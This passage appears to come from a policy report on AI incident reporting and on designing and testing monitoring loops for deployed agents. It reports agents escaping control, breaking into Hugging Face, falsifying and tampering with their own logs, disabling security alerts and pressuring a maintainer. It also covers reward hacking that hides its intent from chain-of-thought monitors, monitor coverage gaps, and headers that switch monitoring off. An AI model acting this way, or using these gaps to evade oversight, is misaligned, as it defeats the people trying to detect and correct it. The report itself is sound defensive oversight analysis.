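| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | discovers the incident | Only some cases of deception |
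| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | determines that an incident occurred | As in California |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | None | Not applicable | Yes |

Article 73 has the most detailed deadlines in the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for those uses to 2 December 2027, and for safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before those dates, but companies should check whether its own start date has moved, because it is in a different part of the Act from the main high-risk duties.

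Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must now follow Article 55, and the code of practice defines "without undue delay" in days. A company that signs the code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It must report a death within ten days and other serious harm within 15. Reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

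SB 53 has a narrow definition of what a company must report. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in order to get round controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk

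Only the last of the four can cover an event that hasn't yet hurt anyone, so an incident in which an agent breaks into another company and steals credentials may fall outside all of them. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts the same definition but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The governor's office said the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

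When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how long it is. Suppose an alarm goes off on Monday at 9 a.m., triage ends at 1 p.m. with a suspicion that an agent disrupted a power grid, and investigators confirm it on Friday afternoon. Under the code, the company has to report by 1 p.m. on Wednesday, two days before the investigation ends. If the company instead had 72 hours from Friday's confirmation, it could wait until the following Monday. Starting the clock at suspicion produces more reports that turn out to be wrong, but starting it only once the company determines that an incident occurred gives the company a reason to investigate slowly.

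None of these deadlines limits how long an incident can go unnoticed. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga describes how a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about another breach 84 days after it happened. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in emphasising such cases, but the concern about outside victims is reasonable. Under the US practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems were only a route to another target, but no deadline is given.

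### Which incidents companies report

A company also has to judge whether an event is serious enough to report. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, about the break-in at Hugging Face. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* (2026) says OpenAI didn't file a report about agents that targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026. Outside researchers made that case public and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this.

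Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the company reported it even though it hardly meets the legal definition of a serious incident. Ten days later, Euractiv said the company hadn't reported it. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) says a European Commission spokesman had confirmed receiving "an incident report from OpenAI", but this may have been the report about Hugging Face.

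The code is meant to make reporting less risky: its recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with European data protection law, where reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but says the principle may not hold in practice. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, so a cautious lawyer may still advise reporting as little as possible.

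Under the code, companies don't have to report each near miss to the AI Office. Hennis notes, however, that they must take near misses into account when they identify risks, and that a near miss can require them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. They therefore have to collect information about near misses.

The US agencies go further and invite developers to share near misses, which they define as events that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Their definition of a control incident leaves out actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. A developer may not know at first whether an attacker was involved, so it should send the first notice before finding out.

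### What authorities do with the reports

Regulators first use a report to ask questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

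An authority can also combine reports that look minor on their own. SC Media's *One report, many missions*, an opinion article about cyberattacks, gives the example of one company that sees odd logins, another that finds malicious software and a third whose operations fail. Together, these reports may reveal a single campaign. The article argues that people should judge a reporting system by the warnings it sends back to companies.

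If other companies don't hear about a near miss, they can repeat the mistake with worse results. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

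The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it voluntary reports of hazards and mistakes. NASA runs the system, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, never learns who wrote a report. Expert analysts read every report, call the writer if they need details and then remove anything that identifies the people involved. They send urgent hazards to the FAA, airports or manufacturers, and publish others in a database and a monthly newsletter.

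People who file reports also get some legal protection. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. About 100,000 reports arrive in a typical year but, as with the AI incident databases, this count doesn't measure how often incidents happen.

AI has no comparable system in wide use, as Sidhu and colleagues note, but near misses do occur. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions on real systems or people in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm, so a rule based on actual harm would not cover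 the case.

Aviation's confidentiality would be hard to copy. Thousands of pilots could have written a given report, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a description of the incident may identify the company. Individual employees could still report confidentially, and legal protection for honest reports doesn't depend on anonymity.

### Early warnings without a flood

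Wide reporting gives authorities a chance to find patterns before anyone gets hurt, and early reports let other companies protect themselves while an attack is still going on. Reporting also takes work, since staff have to write the reports and someone has to read them.

If 15 developers each reported every alarm that proved real, and each had the 8.1 a day that the company's two-stage system finds, the authority would receive about 44,000 reports a year. At two hours per report, it would need about 52 full-time analysts to assess them. That is about half the 100 staff that the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended for the AI Office's whole safety unit. An urgent report could then wait for days behind routine ones.

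Aviation handles more than twice that number because its analysts first sort the reports and study only some in full. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly distinguishes formal reports to an authority from a continuing exchange of knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. A developer could report ongoing danger within hours, in a few lines and on suspicion alone. It could report near misses monthly, in a fixed format that software can sort. Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it and the effects.

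Overlapping reporting duties add work without adding information. Under a planned US rule, companies that run critical infrastructure will have to report significant cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. Many defence contractors already have to report to the Department of Defense within 72 hours, and listed companies have four days to tell investors. A single break-in by an AI agent could trigger several of these duties while the engineers needed for the reports are still trying to stop it. SC Media proposes that companies report once and the government pass the report on. This would save effort, but it would work for AI only if the agencies agreed on what to report, and they currently disagree even on whether someone must be hurt before an incident has to be reported.

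## Changing the frequency and the rules as evidence comes in

The law fixes most reporting deadlines, but a company can change its own sampling intervals, coverage and alarm thresholds as it learns more about a system. It makes sense to monitor more closely when warning signs increase and less closely when monitoring has found no problems. But each change affects what the company sees next, so a badly designed rule for making these changes can hide problems.

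### Switching rules from factory inspection

Factories have used rules of this kind for decades. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from each batch of goods and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the number of defects. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition of the standard ISO 2859-1, starts every supplier on normal inspection. Tightened inspection generally allows fewer defects in a sample of the same size, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the counts that trigger each change:

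| Change | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 rejected batches among 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | 5 accepted batches in a row |
| Tightened to discontinued | 5 rejected batches while on tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | A switching score of at least 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 rejected batch |

The inspector adds two or three points to the switching score for each good batch, depending on the sampling plan, and starts again from zero after a bad one. Reaching a score of 30 takes 10 to 15 good batches in a row. An older US military standard required ten, according to SQC Online's *Switching Between Normal, Reduced, and Tightened Inspection (Military Standard 105E, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4)*.

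Trust takes much longer to gain than to lose under these rules. ISO also makes tighter inspection automatic, to protect the customer, but lets a "responsible authority" decide whether to relax it. The new edition further rewards consistently good quality by having the inspector skip randomly chosen batches.

The method can be used on operations and on data or records, as well as on physical goods (ISO, 1999). Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, notes that "supplier" in the new switching rules includes internal suppliers. The team that maintains an AI agent could therefore count as a supplier.

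### Switching rules for a deployed agent

Suppose the company has an agent that handles 2,000 refund requests a day. The company treats each day as a batch, and reviewers check a random sample of sessions for refunds the agent had no authority to give. Normally 0.5% of sessions contain one. The last two columns show how often a day's batch fails at that rate and at 3%, the rate after a faulty update.

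| Level | Sessions checked per day | Day fails at | Days failing at 0.5% | Days failing at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 | 3 bad refunds | 0.8% | 43% |
| Tightened | 80 | 2 bad refunds | 6% | 70% |
| Reduced | 32 | 2 bad refunds | 1.1% | 25% |

Suppose the reviewers find one, three, two and four bad refunds in the first four days after the update. Days 2 and 4 fail, so tightened review begins on day 5. The reviewers find two more bad refunds on day 5 and three on day 6, and both days fail. Engineers withdraw the update at the end of day 6. If the next five days pass, normal review resumes on day 12.

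On average, the company would move to tightened review about five days after such an update. If nothing were wrong, it would do so only about once in 12 years. Lorden's formula gives a delay of about four days for the same frequency of false alarms, so using a simple switching rule adds only about a day in this case.

The rule for stopping is much too slow, though. If the engineers waited for five failures under tightened review, the agent could keep issuing refunds for about 12 days, including some 700 bad ones. A factory can wait because it can reject each bad batch before anyone uses the goods, whereas the agent has already paid out the money. The company should use the switching rules to decide how much to review, and a separate alarm to decide when to stop the agent.

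Reduced review saves 48 checks a day, which is eight hours of work, or $480 at $60 an hour. But if a faulty update arrives during reduced review, returning to normal review takes four extra days on average. At 60 bad refunds a day and $100 each, those four days cost $24,000, as much as 50 days of reduced review would save. Reducing review therefore saves money only if faulty updates are more than 50 days apart on average.

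The company can avoid most of this loss by returning to normal review whenever it updates the agent. This also fits ISO's approach of applying the rules separately to each production process. A new version of a model is arguably a new process, so the old version's clean record shouldn't count towards the new version's.

### Varying the time between looks

A company can also look again sooner after a suspicious figure. Suppose it uses a Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations to track the daily flag rate from earlier, which averages 20 with a standard deviation of 2. It now waits 42 hours instead of 24 after a figure within 0.67 standard deviations of the average, and only six hours after any other. When nothing is wrong, half the figures fall in each group, so the average wait is still 24 hours.

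*Anomaly Detection for Compositional Data using VSI MEWMA control chart* (2022) describes how to fairly compare a chart that varies its sampling interval with one that keeps it fixed. Both should take the same average time to raise a false alarm, and the better chart is the one that raises a real alarm sooner. The table applies this test to the example. Each check uses a fresh sample of the same size, the problem starts at a random moment, and both charts raise a false alarm about once every 370 days.

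| Shift, in standard deviations | Look every 24 hours | Look after 6 or 42 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 days | 33 days |
| 2 | 5.8 days | 2.9 days |
| 3 | 1.5 days | 1.1 days |
| 5 | 0.5 days | 0.8 days |

Varying the interval cuts the detection delay by a quarter for the smallest shift and by half for the next smallest. It slows detection of the largest shift, because such a shift probably starts during a long wait and the first check afterwards will almost certainly catch it. The long wait must also meet the deadline condition, however clean the last figure was.

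A CUSUM checked at a fixed daily interval detects the shift of one standard deviation in about ten days. Adding up evidence across checks therefore helps far more than varying the time between them, though a company can do both.

There is little evidence from AI systems. Naing ran a small simulation of oversight in which the monitor had to stop an AI system before it committed to a harmful action. Checking more often led to more successful stops, but a monitor that was poor at telling danger from safety produced too many false alarms, and a slow one lost the benefit of frequent checks. A schedule that accounted for rare, extreme risks gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. Naing calls the result a consistency check, and it can't show how large these effects would be in a real company.

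### When reviewers see only what the monitor flags

Adaptive rules need accurate data, and reviewing only flagged cases gives the company misleading data. If reviewers examine only the alarms from the monitor that catches eight of the ten harmful sessions each day, they will know of only those eight, and the monitor's detection rate will appear to be 100%. If attackers find a new method that the monitor can't recognise, the company's figures won't change.

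The error grows when the company uses those figures to set the threshold. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions at first. To reduce false alarms, the company raises the threshold every quarter as far as it can while still catching 90% of the harmful sessions it knew about in the previous quarter. At each review, the company concludes that the monitor has kept 90% of the known cases. But the lost cases drop out of the next review, so after four changes the real detection rate is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The number of confirmed cases also falls from 9 to 5.9 a day, which managers may take as a sign that the agents have improved.

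OpenAI notes that safeguards that block actions also limit what it can learn about how its models would act without them. For example, if a system blocks a command and ends the session, nobody finds out whether the agent would have done damage.

Changing the amount of review can also bias the overall average rate of bad sessions. Suppose the refund agent spends 90 days on reduced review with 0.5% bad sessions and ten days on normal review with 3%. The true average for the 100 days is 0.75%. If the company pools all the sessions it reviewed, it gets about 1.04%, because it reviewed more sessions per day when the agent was doing badly. Averaging the daily rates instead gives the correct 0.75%.

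Reviewers who see only the cases a monitor flags can also check some cases chosen independently of the monitor, for example through random audits of unflagged sessions. Users' reactions are another way to find such cases. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models at OpenAI examine users' responses to answers for signs of unknown failures. Users miss some failures too, but probably not exactly the same ones as the monitor.

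### What a quiet period can hide

A clean record is good evidence against common problems but very weak evidence against rare ones. Fifteen clean days of normal review cover 1,200 of the agent's sessions. If a problem affects one session in 10,000, there is an 89% chance that none of those 1,200 contains it. Even a problem that affects one session in 400, or five a day, has about a 5% chance of being absent from the sample.

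A slow problem may not appear until after the company has relaxed its reviews, and an attacker can deliberately behave well until then. An agent can also stop the alerts itself. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Relaxing reviews because the alerts had stopped would have made things worse, so a company should count a day without alerts as clean only if it has checked that the monitor was working.

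The safest approach is to set a minimum rate of review that the company never goes below, even when its record is clean. The deadline condition limits the time between reviews. Two other calculations, one for rare problems and one for strategic ones, determine how many sessions the company has to check.

For rare problems, the company first decides how rare a problem it must be able to find, and by when. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a problem that affects a share *p* of sessions, it needs to check about 3/*p* sessions. For a problem that affects one session in 500, that is about 1,500 sessions, or 50 a day if the company wants to find it within 30 days.

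For strategic problems, such as the employee stealing customer data, the chance of detection has to be high enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a customer who tricks the agent gains $100, but loses an account worth $4,900 if caught. The company has to catch more than 100/(100 + 4,900), or 2%, of such attempts, so it has to check more than 40 of the 2,000 daily sessions at random.

The minimum is the larger of the two numbers, 50 sessions a day. The reduced plan of 32 is below both, and under it a customer would make about $20 per attempt on average. If reviewers recognise only four in five bad refunds, the minimum rises to 63, and reduced review saves 17 checks a day instead of the 48 saved under the plan of 32.

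### Correcting too hard on old data

A company can also overreact to figures that are accurate but late. Suppose it aims for 100 false alarms a day, and a new group of customers raises the number to 140. Each week, the company adjusts the alarm threshold to correct the excess, but triage is slow and the latest complete figures are two weeks old.

Let *x* be the excess over the target, *g* the share of the reported excess that each adjustment removes, and *d* the age of the data in weeks:

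*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *g* × *x*(*t* − *d*)

The table shows false alarms per day for a two-week delay and three strengths of correction. The new customers arrive at the start of week 0.

| Week | *g* = 1 | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | 100 | 120 | 132 |
| 4 | 60 | 100 | 124 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 116 |
| 6 | 20 | 70 | 110 |
| 7 | 60 | 70 | 105 |
| 8 | 140 | 80 | 102 |
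| 9 | 220 | 95 | 100 |
| 10 | 260 | 110 | 99 |

With full correction (*g* = 1), the first adjustment brings the number to exactly 100 in week 3. But the next figures to arrive are from week 1, when the excess was still 40, so the company removes another 40, and does the same a week later. By week 5 the threshold is so strict that the monitor misses many harmful sessions. The company notices the shortfall, again two weeks late, and loosens the threshold too far. Each swing is larger than the last, and in week 9 there are 220 false alarms a day, well above the 144 alarms that the company's four reviewers can check.

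The swings die out only if *g* is below a limit that depends on the delay:

| Age of the data | Swings die out if *g* is below | No overshoot if *g* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 2 | 1 |
| 1 week | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 weeks | 0.62 | 0.15 |

A correction of 0.5 is within the limit for two-week-old data, but it still overshoots by 30 alarms and takes months to settle. A correction of 0.2 gets close to the target in eight weeks and barely overshoots.

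The company also needs some margin because it doesn't know exactly how the threshold affects the number of alarms. If changing the threshold has twice the expected effect, an intended *g* of 0.5 is really 1, and the swings grow.

For a weekly threshold based on two-week-old data, the company should therefore correct about 15% to 20% of the excess at a time. Alternatively, it can make one full correction and then leave the threshold alone for three weeks, until the effect appears in the figures. In the example, the full correction reaches the target in week 3, much sooner than the small weekly steps, but it depends on a good estimate of the threshold's effect and on the excess not being just one unusual week. Faster triage would help more than either method, because fresher data allow stronger corrections.

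### When monitoring changes what the model learns

A developer can also use its monitor to correct the model, by lowering the reward in training whenever the monitor finds misconduct. However, this can teach the model to evade the monitor.

OpenAI's researchers tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published in March 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. A weaker model, GPT-4o, read the chain of thought and was good at spotting plans to cheat. The researchers then made GPT-4o's assessment part of the reward, so reasoning about cheating lowered the reward.

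With a little of this training, the model cheated less and did more of the tasks properly. With more, it still cheated at a significant rate but stopped writing down its intention, so GPT-4o could no longer detect the cheating from the reasoning.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can occur. Suppose a model cheats openly in 10% of its attempts and covertly in 1%. If the penalty eliminates the open cheating, the total falls from 11% to 1%, a real improvement. But covert cheating still earns the full reward, so training strengthens it. If its rate grows by a fifth each round, it reaches about 11% after 13 rounds, so the model cheats about as often as it did at the start, but the monitor flags nothing.

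Later evidence seemed reassuring at first. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a March 2026 study in which researchers asked models to follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" when answering a genetics question. Across more than 13 models, the success rate ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most models stayed below 10%. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Telling models they were being monitored raised the rate by at most four percentage points.

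The two studies don't contradict each other, because this test measures whether a model can hide something when told to, not what it can learn over many rounds of training that reward concealment. The results are also dated. According to Diario TI, OpenAI said in October 2026 that its advanced models, including Astra, had gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals.

OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some training runs, including runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The 2025 study also suggests that a small amount of such grading may do little harm, but nobody has established how much is safe.

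OpenAI's current monitors leave the reward unchanged because changing it could teach the model to conceal its cheating. The company also keeps each flagged sample in training, NDTV Profit reports. Removing flagged samples would also favour concealment, because the model would still learn from the cheating that the monitor missed but not from the cheating that it caught.

The drawback is that the model keeps earning rewards for behaviour the developer knows is bad. If an agent uses someone else's credentials to finish a task and receives full marks, training makes it more likely to do so again. The habit could also spread to other tasks.

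A developer can reduce this problem without penalising the reasoning. If the model passes tests by making the program exit early, engineers can fix the tests to prevent this. They can also revoke the credentials the agent misused, or penalise the model for actions recorded in system logs. A model could still learn to avoid detection in the logs, but hiding an action is usually harder than leaving a sentence out of its reasoning. These remedies take time, though, and engineers can apply them only to misconduct they understand.

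OpenAI's use of flags to help decide whether to change or pause a run also puts some pressure on the model, because a developer that keeps discarding runs with many flags may end up with a model that hides its misconduct well. But a few such decisions put far less pressure on it than a penalty on every attempt. On present evidence, it's sensible to leave the reward unchanged and fix the tasks, provided the developer is willing to pause a run when it can't fix them quickly enough.

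### What can change automatically

The company can let software make changes that add scrutiny or stay within narrow limits, and require a person to approve changes that reduce what the company will see later. ISO similarly distinguishes between tightening and relaxing scrutiny.

| Automatic | Only by a recorded human decision |
|---|---|
| Tightening review, and returning to normal after five good batches | Moving to reduced review, or lowering the minimum rate |
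| Looking again sooner after a suspicious figure | Lengthening the longest allowed interval |
| Small weekly corrections to the threshold, up to a fixed limit | Changing the target number of false alarms or the limit |
| Returning to normal review after an update | Changing the monitor's model, its instructions or the definition of harm |
| Pausing an agent | Restarting it after a serious alarm |
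| Recording flags during training | Using flags to change the reward |

Rules that automatically increase review of one agent after failures should also keep every other agent at or above its minimum level of review, because an attacker could provoke failures in one agent to draw reviewers away from another.

For each human decision, the record should include the old and new settings, the evidence, the expected effect and the name of the person who approved it. An expiry date is also useful because if reduced review lapses after 90 days unless someone renews it, the company won't still be relying on a clean record from two years ago. In an emergency, the engineer on duty can make a temporary change that expires after a day and explain it afterwards.

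Changing the monitor requires the most care, because it breaks the comparison with earlier data. Suppose the old monitor flags 20 of every 10,000 actions and the new one flags 26. If the company switches without adjusting the expected average, the CUSUM will raise an alarm within a few days even though the agents haven't changed. If the company resets the average to 26 without checking, it may hide a real increase that happened in the same week. Running both monitors on the same traffic for two weeks shows how much of the difference comes from the monitor.

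None of these controls work if people or agents can change the settings without approval. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. According to Diario TI, they found that two settings in a request's headers switched off monitoring for new agents, and the software sending the request could control both.

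## Testing whether the loop works

An empty alarm queue can mean that nothing has gone wrong or that the monitor has missed a problem. Judging a monitoring system therefore requires evidence besides its own alarms.

### Counting what the monitor examines

A test of the loop should check coverage first, because a monitor can't detect anything in activity it never receives. The monitor's own log is a poor measure of coverage, since it usually omits the same activity. The tester needs to compare the log with a count from a system that neither the monitor nor the agents control, such as the billing records for computing time.

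Suppose these records show a million agent sessions in a day at the company from the earlier examples, while the monitor's log shows 930,000. The monitor has examined 93% of the sessions. But if those sessions average 20 actions and the missing ones average 100, it has examined 18.6 million of 25.6 million actions, or 73%. Long sessions may well go missing more often, because a machine has more time to fail while they run. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, an estimated 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of restarts and early terminations.

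The tester should match individual sessions instead of comparing totals. If the monitor's log lists 50,000 sessions twice and omits another 50,000, the totals still agree.

High overall coverage can also leave the riskiest work unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI reported leaving less than 0.1% of its traffic unmonitored, yet its monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the breach. In a million sessions, 0.1% is 1,000, which could include every session in which an agent practises breaking into computers. In March 2026, a METR researcher found that Anthropic's internal monitoring left out any work that agents had delegated to other agents and all traffic outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool. According to Diario TI, an outside review of OpenAI's earlier system found that about a tenth of the internal coding traffic meant for monitoring may have gone unreviewed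 between May and July. The review was published in October 2026.

The second count must come from records that agents can't edit. About one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to tamper with their own activity records, according to The Indian Express. Even a reliable count misses activity that neither system records, such as code an agent runs on someone else's server with stolen credentials.

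### Planting known cases

Testers can check what happens to activity that the monitor does examine by creating harmful sessions and mixing them into normal traffic without telling the reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration already tests airport screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray displays, and US clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results the regulator knows but they don't. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes that AI companies run similar tests by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and then report the share that neither the monitors nor the human reviewers catch.

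Suppose the company plants 100 harmful sessions and follows each one to the end:

| Stage | Cases remaining | Share kept from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Testers plant the cases | 100 | |
| The monitor examines them | 95 | 95% |
| The monitor raises an alarm | 80 | 84% |
| Automated filters pass the alarm to a person | 68 | 85% |
| The reviewer recognises the problem | 54 | 79% |
| Someone stops the agent in time | 45 | 83% |

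No stage loses much more than a fifth of the cases it receives, yet the loop contains fewer than half of the planted cases. The company could still accurately advertise a detection rate of 84%. Because only 100 cases were planted, the true share that the loop contains could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 55%.

Published tests tend to stop at the third row. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Whether a person sees a flagged transcript therefore depends on the filters in between, and Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review. Pistillo's employer,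 the non-profit Apollo Research, has planted failures to test monitors at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review the monitors' alarms.

Each drill should also record when the harmful action happens, when the alarm goes off, when the review starts and when someone stops the agent. In the September case at OpenAI, a person began reviewing the alarm within 18 minutes, but the company didn't stop the run until two and a half hours later, according to Pistillo and colleagues. A drill that ended when the reviewer opened the alert would have left out almost 90% of the response time.

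Testers should run drills at random hours, including nights and weekends, and check what happens when many alarms arrive at once. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident with 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 reviews a week, though a company would presumably work faster in an emergency. The four reviewers in the earlier example, who can check 144 alarms a day, would need 35 days. It's best to run this drill on a separate copy of the queue so that planted alarms don't delay real ones. In every drill, someone outside the review team has to hold the list of planted cases and be ready to call off the response before it affects a real customer.

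The main weakness of planted cases is that they resemble problems the testers already know. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks during training. But when a model could read the monitor's reasoning and rewrite the hacks repeatedly, about 40% of those tested fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically adversarial, and few real agents would get so many attempts. Even so, the 90% figure overstates how reliably the monitor would catch an agent that is trying to hide.

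Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that monitors are particularly likely to miss slow and persistent attempts, coordination that is visible only across a group of agents, agents editing their own logs, and authorised tools used for an unintended purpose. A set of planted cases that leaves these out will make the monitor look better than it is.

Suspecting a test also distorts its results. Airport screeners who know that fictitious weapons exist may look harder for them. Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate real detection because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that models took far fewer covert actions in a test after special training, but cautions that part of the improvement may have come from models getting better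 at recognising tests.

To make planted cases harder to recognise, testers can take a real session and change only one or two actions. They can then show another model pairs of sessions, one real and one planted, and ask it to pick out the planted one. If that model is right much more than half the time, the monitor may be detecting the artificial style of the planted sessions instead of the harm.

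### Replaying past incidents

Replays of past incidents, such as OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face breach, don't have this problem, because real agents produced the behaviour.

The tester should use incidents that the engineers have not yet seen, so that the results don't benefit from hindsight. Suppose the company has records of 12 incidents and uses eight to improve the monitor and the other four to test it. Catching all four would be encouraging but weak evidence, because a monitor that detects 47% of incidents would do the same about one time in 20. The tester should also replay several ordinary weeks with the same settings to count the false alarms.

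The replay should include only the data that the monitor would have had at the time. Charnock and colleagues report that agents in the Hugging Face breach learned to falsify the record of their commands, which affected about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed. If investigators have since corrected those records, replaying the corrected versions gives the monitor evidence it would not have had.

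The tester also has to decide when the incident began. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* says that the first escape attempts came on 9 July and that OpenAI discovered its own models had attacked Hugging Face about nine days later, on the weekend of 18 July. The delay is 67 days if counted from the agents' first unsanctioned messages in May. Companies will be tempted to choose the shorter figure, so the tester should count from the earliest sign in any record, including records the monitor didn't read.

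### Auditing what the monitor didn't flag

Planted cases and replays test only for known problems. To look for unknown ones, and to avoid learning only from flagged cases, the company can have people examine a random sample of activity that raised no alarm.

If a share *p* of the unflagged cases is bad, the chance that *n* random cases are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on *p*:

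*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided *n* is above 30. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can't rule out a death rate of 3%.

The table applies the rule to the company's roughly one million unflagged sessions a day, assuming every audit finds nothing and takes ten minutes.

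| Unflagged sessions audited | 95% upper bound | Harmful sessions missed per day could be as many as | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 50,000 |

The company's monitor catches eight harmful sessions a day and misses two. Even 50,000 hours of audits that found no harmful sessions would establish only that it misses at most ten a day, a detection rate of at least 8/18, or 44%. This helps explain why OpenAI, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, could not yet confidently measure how much its March 2026 monitor missed in real traffic. Random audits are much better at revealing common failures. If 1% of the unflagged sessions broke a rule, 300 audits would give a 95% chance of finding one.

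The bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n* if the audit finds one bad case, and to about 6.3/*n* if it finds two. The bound also depends on the auditor recognising every bad case. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, 3/*n* becomes 3.75/*n*.

A company can also audit a fixed share of its unflagged activity, as OpenAI does with the random 5% it sends past its probes. A 5% audit has a 95% chance of leaving out each unflagged occurrence of a behaviour, so the chance that it includes at least one of *k* occurrences is 1 − 0.95^*k*. The behaviour must occur 14 times for an even chance and 59 times for a 95% chance. At two occurrences a day, that takes about a week and a month, respectively. At one a week, it takes 14 weeks and 59 weeks, which is far too slow for anything that does serious damage the first time.

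These figures apply only if the audit samples each occurrence independently. If the company samples whole sessions and an agent misbehaves 59 times in one session, the audit has only a 5% chance of including any of it. Someone also has to review the sample and recognise the problem. If reviewers recognise 80% of the sampled occurrences, the figures rise from 14 and 59 to 17 and 74.

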